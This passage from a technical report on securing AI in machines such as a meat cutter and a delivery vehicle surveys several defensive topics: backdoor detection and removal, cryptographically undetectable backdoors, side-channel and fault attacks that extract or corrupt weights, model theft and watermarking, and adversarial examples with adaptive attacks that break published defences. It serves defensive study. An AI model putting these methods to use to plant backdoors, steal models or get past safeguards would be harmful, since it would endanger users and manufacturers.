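Of these, locating objects is the closest to what the delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector does. AUC can be converted only roughly into detection and false-alarm rates, by assuming that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an AUC of 0.93 then means catching about 67 per cent of backdoored models, and an AUC of 0.75 about 24 per cent.

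The classifiers that examine weights generally did worse on larger models, which have more room to hide a backdoor. They also have to be trained on reference models, and a maker of meat cutters doesn't have hundreds of backdoored outline models. They are most likely to work on a model adapted from a public original, because they can subtract the original weights and examine only the difference.

Several teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 on language models, but the test set contained 12 models, and the backdoored ones all had an attack success rate above 95 per cent. One of the four best detectors fell to about the level of guessing on models with less reliable backdoors, but in an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, less reliable backdoors made little difference. Detectors that did well in one round often did badly on models from another, even when the models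 in both rounds classified images.

### Why most alarms would be false

Half of TrojAI's models were backdoored, which is convenient for a competition and quite unlike a public hub. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor, with a detector that catches 95 per cent and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of clean models. Under the bell-curve assumption, this is a very good detector, with an AUC of 0.99. The expected numbers are

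true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts: 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5

So about 10 alerts are right and 500 are wrong, and the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is 9.5/509, or just under 2 per cent. If 5,000 of the 10,000 models had a backdoor, 95 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be right.

For half of the hub's alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Microsoft's claim that its scanner has "a low false positive rate", reported by The Hacker News (2026), should be judged against that figure. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, running it on the 509 suspects would leave 9 true alerts and 25 false ones. But an accidental shortcut in a clean model may well set off both detectors, and Reese and colleagues say that false alarms of this kind were a problem throughout TrojAI.

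A manufacturer that needs one pretrained model is in a better position than the hub, because it can choose another model if the detector raises an alarm and loses little if the alarm was false. If there is no alarm, the probability of a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. SHASAI's tools could therefore help companies choose components even if the tools are too unreliable to screen a hub. This assumes that the 95 per cent applies to the attack in question, and the results for Narcissus show that this assumption can be very wrong.

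### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors won't solve the problem entirely. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The attacker in their proof trains the model and hands it over, as a contractor would.

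One way to plant a backdoor works for any classifier. The attacker adds a check that reads the least significant digits of the input as a message with a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it answers as before. A tester who can send the model any input but can't inspect it would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof of this assumes that secure signatures exist and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time. A tester who can inspect the model might notice the extra check.

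The other construction withstands even a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but the proof applies to a simpler type of model. This model computes many features of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where each g is a list of random numbers, and adds them up with learned weights. The sign of the sum is the answer. The attacker picks a secret change s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then gives

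cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ cos(2π(g·x + b) + π) = −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every feature changes sign, so their sum changes sign and the answer flips. To anyone without s, the lists look like genuine random numbers. Telling the two apart would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The training is unaltered, so there are no poisoned examples to find.

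The result rules out a detector that works in every case, but TrojAI's teams did find many backdoors that came from poisoned data. The proof for a tester with full access doesn't cover the deep networks that SHASAI's machines probably use, although Goldwasser and colleagues extended it to one kind of small network under a different assumption. In both constructions, the attacker must control the training or at least its random numbers. A manufacturer that trains the model itself, with random numbers it generated, is safe from both.

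### Doing without detection

That is quite feasible for the cutter. The manufacturer can photograph pork loins on its own machine, have two people independently draw some of the outlines, and record where every picture came from. An insider could still poison the data, but would have to avoid detection by colleagues who know what a pork loin looks like. The pretrained part remains a risk because few companies can train a large general model from scratch.

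The usual remedy is to train the downloaded model further on clean data in the hope of removing the backdoor. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. I-BAU and PGBD are specialised removal methods, and the paper proposes PGBD. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the accuracy on clean pictures.

| Treatment | BadNets | Trojan attack |
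|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9%, 92.3% | 100%, 93.0% |
| Further training on clean data | 8.4%, 92.7% | 99.9%, 93.3% |
| I-BAU | 1.8%, 89.6% | 10.4%, 63.9% |
| PGBD | 0.8%, 90.7% | 6.8%, 83.6% |

Further training nearly removed one backdoor and had no effect on the other, but accuracy looked excellent in both cases. A manufacturer that doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell which result it got. The specialised methods weakened both backdoors, but against the Trojan attack they reduced accuracy by 9 to 29 percentage points.

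Backdoors are even harder to defend against in models trained on larger images. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reports over 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one defence, Metasift, stopped the attacks and left a usable model. The others either left the backdoor working or destroyed the model's accuracy. Metasift cleans the data before training, so it can't help someone who has downloaded only the weights. One of the researchers, Stjepan Picek, is Radboud University's listed contact for SHASAI, and another works at IKERLAN, but the study appeared in the month the project began and is unlikely to be a result of it.

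The same researchers reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that over 73 per cent of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of tiny images. Only about 58 per cent of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. SHASAI's partners have seen first-hand that good results on small images mean little, so they should test their own tools on full-size images from the three machines.

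For language models, TrojAI scored backdoor removal methods by multiplying the share of the attack's success they eliminated by the share of the model's general ability they preserved. On a leaderboard from the end of 2024, the best of seven entries scored 0.52, where 1 would be perfect.

Other defences can neutralise a trigger without finding it or changing the model. Blurring each picture slightly removes fine patterns, and a little random noise would spoil the hidden signature in Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction, but neither would stop a blue tag from working as a trigger. In the cutter, the clamp is always in a known place, so a few lines of ordinary code in the blade controller can reject any path that comes within a centimetre of it. That rule stops this attack whatever the trigger is, but not a backdoor that makes every chop a millimetre too thick. To detect that, the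 producer would need a scale at the end of the line.

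## Attacks through the hardware, and theft of the model

A manufacturer that has trained a clean model still has to ship it to customers inside a machine, which can't be kept behind a locked door like a bank's servers. An attacker can buy a used meat cutter, borrow a patient's tablet or steal a parked delivery vehicle, then open the case and take as long as they like. They can measure the chip while it works, which may reveal the model's weights, or disturb it so that it computes wrongly. On CORDIS, SHASAI's partners promise "hardening hardware platforms, and safeguarding intellectual property", but they don't name the chips or the methods.

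### Side channels

A chip stores each number as a row of bits, and changing a bit takes a small pulse of current. Replacing 0111 with 1000 changes four bits, so it draws slightly more power and produces a slightly stronger electromagnetic field than replacing 0111 with 0110, which changes one.

To find a weight, the attacker feeds the model known inputs and tests guesses. Suppose the chip multiplies a secret weight by 1, 3 and 5 and writes each product into an empty register. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 9 and 15, which in binary contain two, two and four ones. If the weight is 5, the products are 5, 15 and 25, with two, four and three ones. A signal that stays level and then jumps therefore points to 3. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker records the chip thousands or millions of times and picks the guess whose predictions correlate best with the recordings. Researchers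 have long extracted encryption keys this way. *Guess My Weight* (2026) mentions that power use and emissions can also reveal a neural network's inputs and the types of its layers, and that timing can reveal some of the functions it uses.

A neural network adds up many such products, one after another:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

An attacker who knows the input xⱼ and the previous sum sⱼ₋₁ needs to guess only the weight wⱼ before moving on to the next. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 possible values, which a computer can easily try. Guessing nine weights at once would mean trying about 10⁴¹ combinations.

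Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, showed that this works on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for cameras, drones and robots. Most of the team came from Radboud University, a SHASAI partner. They removed the heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan, and placed a probe beside its power-supply capacitors. An oscilloscope took 10 billion readings a second. They assumed an attacker who knows the model's structure and practises on an identical board first. On the older board, recording took ten days, and working out each weight then took six minutes. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports around 15 million recordings, or about 17 a second.

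In *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers attacked Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the multiplication in modern models. They predicted the combined power use of a group of 32 parallel threads instead of a single thread, and needed far fewer recordings.

| Attack | Target | Recordings needed | Parameters recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, 16-bit weights | Up to 20 million | 9,564, in the first two layers |
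| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights | Up to 3 million | 316, in the first layer |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores, 8-bit weights | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | 288, in the first layer |

These results are far from the theft of a whole model. The network in BarraCUDA has millions of weights. At six minutes per weight, one computer would need 11 years to extract a million of them, though many computers could share the work. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the resources for a full extraction, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

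More computers may not be enough, however. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. This attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to extract a key of AES, the standard encryption method. Making a usable copy took 5,000 recordings for a simple eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer network. For ResNet-18, a common image model, 200,000 recordings were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million.

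One reason is that the chip rounds the running sum. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the sum is 10 and the next product is 0.003, the chip rounds the result back to 10, so the predicted signal is the same for every weight that gives such a small product. Deeper layers are harder still because the numbers in them vary less from one input to the next.

A copy that is right about as often as the original is usually good enough for a thief. Qaiss and colleagues found that making one takes orders of magnitude fewer recordings than extracting the exact weights. Many companies also adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights (a method called LoRA). A thief can download the public model and then needs to extract only the additional weights, as Horvath and colleagues point out. A small manufacturer that adapts a public model this way is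 therefore more exposed to theft than one would expect from the figures for whole networks.

The probe may not have to touch the machine. Kraken also reports picking up emissions from a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, from 100 cm away and through glass while the card ran a language model. The paper calls this part of the work exploratory, and detecting a signal that depends on the weights is much easier than recovering the weights.

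Emissions can also reveal what a user is writing. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a small language model. They identified which of 50 health and privacy words the model was producing with 97.2 per cent accuracy. For words they had not trained the attack on, the correct word was among the top 100 of 128,000 candidates in 67 per cent of cases. The conditions were favourable, because they fixed the processor's speed and had the model produce the word in a known position. The result would matter for SHASAI's communication aid only if the aid ran a language model locally. Even then, somebody close enough to hold a probe to the tablet could probably read the screen.

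### Fault injection

An attacker who wants the machine to fail, rather than to copy its model, can disturb the chip with a dip in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. Breier and Hou's pulse, for example, made a chip skip the check on an update. A fault can also change a weight, and the damage depends on which bit it hits. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form the number e, and ten fraction bits that form the number f. Its value is normally

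(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, s and f are 0 and e is 14, or 01110 in binary, which gives 2⁻¹. If the leftmost exponent bit flips, e becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes

2³⁰⁻¹⁵ = 2¹⁵ = 32,768

A flip in the last fraction bit would change the weight only to about 0.5005. In almost every weight smaller than 1, the leftmost exponent bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, and the weight's product then dominates the sum. Models with 8-bit integer weights are less fragile, because one flip can change a weight by at most 128 on a scale from −128 to 127.

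An attacker can sometimes flip bits with software alone. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely spaced rows, and in an attack called Rowhammer, software reads one row many thousands of times in quick succession to drain charge from its neighbours. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to use Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000. They found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested, then caused another user's model to load its weights onto one of them. A single flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent. The attack took up to 50 attempts, about half an hour per model. Flips in the fraction bits of a weight changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the method flipped no bits on two other Nvidia cards.

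Nvidia responded by recommending error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. The card stores check bits with each block of data, which let it repair one wrong bit or detect two. Lin and colleagues found that error correction slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent and took up 6.5 per cent of the memory.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction doesn't always stop these attacks. A more intense pattern of memory reads flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four Nvidia cards, compared with 16 in GPUHammer, so two or three flips sometimes landed in the same block. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the card until a reset. After four days of preparation, Lin and colleagues also took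 full control of the card's host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this takeover worked on all four cards with error correction on. Lin and colleagues showed it only on the A6000, because the cloud provider of the other three didn't let them switch error correction on.

Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, Nvidia recommends keeping error correction on, restricting which parts of the computer's main memory the card can reach, and watching for unusual numbers of memory errors. A new driver doesn't fully solve the problem. Stronger error correction would help but use more memory and bandwidth.

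Rowhammer is less of a threat to SHASAI's three machines than to a shared server, since they presumably run only their makers' software. An attacker would first have to get a program onto the machine, and might then find it simpler to replace the weights file. The manufacturers' training servers are more exposed if other customers use the same graphics cards.

### Secure boot and the signatures behind it

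Secure boot protects the file of weights against replacement. It starts from a root of trust, the small part of the chip on which all its other security checks depend, and each program checks the next before starting it:

1. When the machine is switched on, the chip runs a short program from memory that nobody can rewrite. The chip also holds the manufacturer's public key, or a fingerprint of it.
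2. This program checks the signature on the boot loader, which starts the operating system.
3. The boot loader checks the operating system.
4. The operating system checks the application and the weights. If any signature is wrong, the machine refuses to start or loads an older version.

Many products stop at the third step, which leaves the weights unprotected. Secure boot also doesn't protect against changes after start-up, such as a flipped bit in working memory. Eurescom's *FORTRESS project launches €4.9M initiative to Quantum-proof Europe´s Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes another EU project that aims to address this problem with continuous attestation.

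FORTRESS mainly addresses the threat that quantum computers pose to secure boot. Secure boot usually relies on RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could break, and a vehicle sold today may still be on the road when one exists. The project is therefore building a version that combines a conventional signature with a quantum-resistant one.

The case of HAWK shows why it makes sense to keep both kinds of signature. HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. An AI model working with one researcher had found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. No product had used it, so nobody had to replace anything.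 But if a manufacturer had built HAWK into the unchangeable part of a chip as the only signature method, it could not have repaired the machines with an update. A machine that requires two valid signatures of different kinds stays safe as long as one of the methods remains unbroken.

### Encrypted memory and trusted execution

Secure boot doesn't keep the weights secret, so the manufacturer can also encrypt them in storage with a key that never leaves the chip. A thief who pulls out the memory card then can't read them. The chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so some processors also encrypt everything they write to working memory. A trusted execution environment protects a program and its data even from the machine's own operating system.

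In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access can defeat this protection on current server processors from Intel and AMD. They built a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). It cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

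The recorded traffic is encrypted, but the processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time. When a program signs something with a secret key, it first fills a table with known values and then looks up entries according to the bits of the key. Because the encryption repeats, an eavesdropper who has recorded the encrypted entries can recognise each one when the program reads it back, and so learn the key piece by piece. One signing operation was enough to obtain an Intel attestation key. With it, the researchers could make an unprotected computer appear protected, including to customers of Nvidia's trusted execution system.

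The chip makers don't intend to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and announces no countermeasures. This position is defensible for a guarded data centre, so Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a computer is in a secure location before trusting it. A computer in a delivery vehicle would never pass that check.

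The small chips in SHASAI's machines probably have a simpler kind of trusted execution, which separates programs from each other but often leaves memory unencrypted. It is still useful against an intruder coming in over the network, but the partners would need to test the particular chip before relying on it against the machine's owner.

### Masking, shuffling and repeated computation

Encryption also fails against a side channel, because the chip computes with the decrypted weights. Masking addresses this by splitting each weight with a fresh random number r:

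w × x = (w − r) × x + r × x

The chip computes the two products separately and never handles w itself, so a recording of either product alone reveals nothing about the weight. But the chip has to multiply twice instead of once, which at least doubles that part of the work. Horvath and colleagues warn that masking may be too slow for real-time systems. Masking also works better with integer weights than with floating-point ones, because rounding makes the split inexact.

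Shuffling takes less computation. The chip processes the weights in a random order, so the attacker no longer knows which moment in a recording belongs to which weight. With nine weights in a group, the right one is in the expected place in only one recording out of nine, which cuts the correlation to about a ninth. The number of recordings needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so it rises roughly 81-fold. The average of 300,000 recordings for the Orin Nano in BarraCUDA would become about 24 million, not much more than the same team recorded from the older board in ten days. An attacker who adds up the signal from all nine moments would need fewer. Shuffling alone therefore delays a patient attacker by days or weeks.

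The chip can detect faults by doing a calculation twice and comparing the results. Suppose the vehicle's detector takes 20 milliseconds per picture and the camera delivers one every 33 milliseconds. Running the detector twice takes 40 milliseconds, so the vehicle would have to skip some pictures or carry a faster chip, which uses more energy. The second run also doesn't catch a flipped bit in a stored weight, because both runs use the same wrong number. The software can catch that error by recomputing the fingerprint of the weights every few minutes. Repetition makes most sense for short, critical steps such as the signature check at start-up, where it adds very little time. An attacker may still disturb both runs in the same way, as with the two-core car chips.

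None of these measures is worth its cost while an open debug port still lets a thief read the weights directly.

### Extraction by queries

Model extraction by queries is a way to steal a model without opening the machine. The attacker sends the model inputs and works backwards from its answers. For a single artificial neuron with one input, y = max(0, wx + b), this takes only simple algebra. If x = 1 gives 5 and x = 2 gives 8, then w = 3 and b = 2. In a whole network, the attacker looks for the points at which individual neurons switch on, since the slope of the output changes there, and uses them to reconstruct the weights. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the known methods work on fairly small or simple networks and typically need 64-bit precision, far more than the chips in most machines use.

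Training an imitation is usually more practical. The thief collects a large number of pictures, records the model's output for each one, and uses these outputs as labels to train a new model. The copy will have different weights from the original but may perform nearly as well, and the thief does not have to label the pictures by hand.

The provider of an online model can limit the number of queries, round the scores or return only the final answer. At 1,000 answers a day per account, a thief who needs a million answers would take more than two and a half years with one account, but only ten days with 100. Horvath and colleagues note that such limits don't apply to someone who measures the hardware.

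Query limits are also of little use when the thief has the machine. A detector that processes 30 pictures a second can process a million in just over nine hours, and a limit would stop the vehicle from detecting what is on the road. The designers can at least make the model's outputs hard to collect. If the only visible result is whether the vehicle brakes, each query reveals very little. The eye tracker has to report exactly where the user is looking, so its model is the easiest of the three to imitate. The cutter's output is visible in the cuts it makes, but the thief needs a pork loin for each query unless the camera accepts photographs.

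When machines such as vehicles are sold in large numbers, they all contain the same AI model, so a thief needs to open only one to copy it. A manufacturer can give each vehicle its own encryption key, which stops a thief who breaks one key from sending commands to the other vehicles but doesn't prevent this copying.

### Proving theft with watermarks and fingerprints

If prevention fails, the owner may still be able to prove that a competitor's product contains the stolen model. A watermark is a hidden behaviour that the owner trains into the model for this purpose. The owner of a classifier with ten classes could create 100 meaningless pictures, give each a random label and include them in the training data. An unrelated model would match about ten of the labels by chance. If a suspect model matches 60, the result is almost certainly not a coincidence.

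To fingerprint a model, its owner searches for inputs on which it makes unusual mistakes and records its answers. (This is unrelated to the fingerprint of a file.) A copy tends to repeat these mistakes, while a model trained independently makes different ones. Fingerprinting doesn't alter the model, so it also works for models already on the market. The evidence is weaker, though, because two models trained on the same public data may share mistakes.

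A thief who copies a model's weights exactly also copies its watermark. The usual way to remove the watermark is to train the model further. A watermark of this kind is technically a backdoor planted by the owner, so tests of backdoor removal give some idea of whether it would survive. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, further training nearly removed one backdoor and left another intact, and the specialised methods that weakened the second also reduced accuracy. An owner therefore can't assume that a watermark will last, though a thief may have to damage the model to remove it. Those tests used small images and triggers designed for attacks, so the results could differ for a real watermark.

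Imitation through queries is a harder case. The thief trains a new model only on the original's answers to the thief's own pictures. Those pictures do not include the owner's 100 secret ones, so the watermark may not carry over at all. A fingerprint is more likely to carry over, because the imitation copies some of the original's mistakes along with its correct answers.

Even with a clear match, the owner has to convince a court. The owner needs access to the suspect product and should have deposited the secret pictures with a third party before the dispute, or the competitor will say that the owner chose them afterwards to fit. Going to court is realistic against a rival who sells meat cutters in Europe, but it doesn't help against someone who keeps the copy private and uses it to work out which pattern on the street will hide a pedestrian from the delivery vehicle.

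SHASAI's partners will also have to reconcile watermarking with their promise to detect backdoors in pretrained models. A detection tool may flag a legitimate watermark as a backdoor, and a thief could use the same tool to find and remove the watermark.

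## Testing AI systems with automated attacks

A thief can prepare an evasion attack by using a stolen model to find a pattern that will hide a pedestrian from the model. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The manufacturer can run the same search on its own model before it sells the machine. SHASAI's partners promise a virtual testing platform that will automate such work and, according to CORDIS, cover both "AI and infrastructure-specific threats". The abstract doesn't specify a simulator or any particular attack.

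### What a testing platform contains

A platform for the delivery vehicle would need a simulated copy of the machine: a virtual street, a model of the camera, the vehicle's actual detection and control software, and a model of how the vehicle steers and brakes. It would also need a library of attack programs that alter the pictures, put a virtual poster in the scene, delay the video or forge a command.

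The library of defences holds the countermeasures that testers can switch on. For image models, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) distinguishes special training, filters that clean the picture before the model receives it, and detectors that flag suspicious pictures. The last component, scoring, should record what the machine did as well as what the model answered, since a vehicle may stop in time even if the model misses a person in one picture.

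The main reason to automate is the number of combinations. Testing 20 attacks in 50 street scenes, on a vehicle with each of five defences and with none, requires 20 × 50 × 6 = 6,000 tests. At a minute each, they take 100 hours on one computer or a night on ten, so a manufacturer could repeat them all after every update.

### How an attacker finds the right change

The attacker wants the change δ that most increases the model's error without exceeding a size limit ε:

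choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ, w), y), with size(δ) ≤ ε

This is training in reverse: the attacker leaves the weights w alone and adjusts the picture x to make the loss L large.

The attacker can do this efficiently with the gradient, a list that gives, for each number in the picture, how fast the loss rises when that number increases. Computing the whole list takes about as much work as one step of training. The simplest attack then moves every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

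δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

Suppose a very simple model multiplies each of the 921,600 numbers in a camera picture by +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. The numbers run from 0 to 1, and a change of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, is hardly visible. If random noise moves each number up or down by ε, most of the effects cancel out and the sum typically changes by about 0.03. If an attacker uses the gradient to choose the direction of each change, all the effects add up and the sum changes by about 29, nearly a thousand times as much. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker.

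In a real network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. After each step, it also brings any number that has gone over the limit back within it. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), PGD is substantially stronger than the single-step attack.

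Computing the gradient requires the weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attacker: those with full access to the model, those who can only query it and see its scores, and those who see only its final answer. An attacker who sees the scores can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. An attacker who sees only the final answer can start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and gradually make it more like the original while keeping the answer wrong. Both methods may take thousands of queries.

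A stranger on the pavement can't query the delivery vehicle's model, so they would have to prepare the attack on a similar public model and hope it also works on the vehicle's. Such transfer attacks often succeed to some degree, because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features of a picture.

### Attacks that have to survive the street

A digital attack can set each pixel exactly, but a printed pattern has to work from 5 and 20 metres away, from the side, and in sun and shade, using only the colours the printer can reproduce. So the attacker looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views with random distances, angles and lighting. Since the pattern doesn't have to be hidden, the limit is usually on the area it covers, not on how much each pixel changes.

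*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed patches on pictures of traffic signs at several distances and angles. Close to 80 per cent of the attacks succeeded when the attacker had access to the model. The prints were on A4 paper, so they were much smaller than real signs.

Commercial cars have proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used patterns prepared on public AI models to try to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four car models sold in the United States. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, though an attack that did work could succeed every time. The success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks.

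One likely reason is that the cars remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. To hide the sign, the pattern has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If it works 90 per cent of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign throughout with a probability of only

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign has a 10 per cent chance of fooling the car at each of 20 moments, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

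The delivery vehicle can't protect pedestrians in quite the same way, because they move and it has to update their positions constantly. If it keeps their positions in memory for too long, it will brake for people who have left, and an attacker could easily use this to stop it. Only a test of the whole vehicle would reveal this problem, because a test of the detector alone leaves out the memory.

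### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may change each picture within the limit ε. The best-known comparison is a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe in *RobustBench*. They attack every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accept lower results from outsiders who find a stronger attack. The limits in the table are the largest permitted change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

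| Pictures and limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Highest-ranked | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | Highest-ranked | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | Ordinary | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | Highest-ranked | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ordinary models get every picture wrong under attack. Nearly all the robust ones come from adversarial training, in which the developer uses the current model to attack each training picture, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the attacked picture right. This multiplies the computation needed for training, because every step includes an attack.

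Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy, which is not clear from the table. The highest-ranked ImageNet model there beats the ordinary one even on clean pictures, but it is a much larger and more modern design. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that the best ordinary ImageNet model reaches 91.0 per cent on clean pictures, so the highest-ranked robust model makes more than twice as many mistakes. Compared with ordinary models of the same design, the robust models lost 4 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the test. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

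A model that resists attacks may still cope poorly with bad weather. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The ordinary model got 74.4 per cent right, while three adversarially trained models got between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of disturbance, but the maker of a delivery vehicle would want to know about the weakness in fog before choosing a model for its score against attackers.

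SHASAI's partners will have to adapt the measure for the eye tracker and the cutter, whose outputs vary continuously. For the eye tracker, they could count the pictures in which the estimated gaze stays within one degree of the true direction.

### Why a passed test proves little

A search that finds no harmful change may just have been a bad search. For any set of attacks,

true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

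so a test gives only an upper limit. Croce and colleagues show this with one model and 50 pictures. The model got 92 per cent right without an attack and 58 per cent under PGD. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks brought it down to 52 per cent, so three pictures that had passed the weaker test failed the stronger one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise warns that such results depend heavily on the attack's settings.

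The error can be far larger when a defence interferes with the attack's search. Suppose the software rounds each colour value to one of eight levels before it reaches the model. A tiny change to the picture usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The measured robust accuracy is high, even though larger changes would fool the model as easily as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then use the result to attack the real system. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted to a particular defence.

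Adaptive attacks have broken most published defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obscured gradients. Tramèr and colleagues then found that all 13 defences they examined, published between 2018 and 2020, could be broken. Adversarial training has held up better, but mostly against the type of change used in training.

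The newest re-test, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), found a similar result for simple image filters that protect AI agents using web shops. When the attacker knew the filter, the agents' robust accuracy fell from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent with image compression and from 39.6 to 12.1 per cent with added noise. Nasr and colleagues also got past 12 defences for language models, most with a success rate above 90 per cent.

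Some defences are hard to test. Diffusion purifiers add noise to a picture and use a generative model to rebuild it without the attacker's change. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one such defence was published with a robust accuracy of 70.64 per cent, while a later evaluation that held the random numbers fixed put the figure for diffusion models at 16.8 per cent. The later figure may be too low, because a real attacker wouldn't normally know the random numbers, but the published figure was probably too high. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that a common shortcut, computing the gradient as if the defence changed nothing, suits compression but not these purifiers, which alter even clean pictures a good deal. If an attack using this shortcut fails, that is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Better tests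 take a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one experiment on a purifier took about 2,000 extra hours of graphics-card time, with an attack on only 100 pictures.

This is a serious problem for an automated platform, since a fixed library of attacks can't include one adapted to a defence that doesn't exist yet. RobustBench handles it by accepting only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no search of their own. SHASAI's platform could instead use these rules to mark results as unreliable when a defence breaks them. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents a tool with an automatic check for gradient masking, which caught 11 of 12 known cases. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64 to 100 per cent.

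AI agents could also write the adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an agent broke 75 per cent of defences written as exercises but only 13 per cent of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke 21 per cent of the real ones. Models have improved greatly since March 2025, so these figures are almost certainly out of date. An agent that studies and attacks each new defence would be more valuable to SHASAI's platform than another hundred fixed attacks.

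### What a guarantee covers

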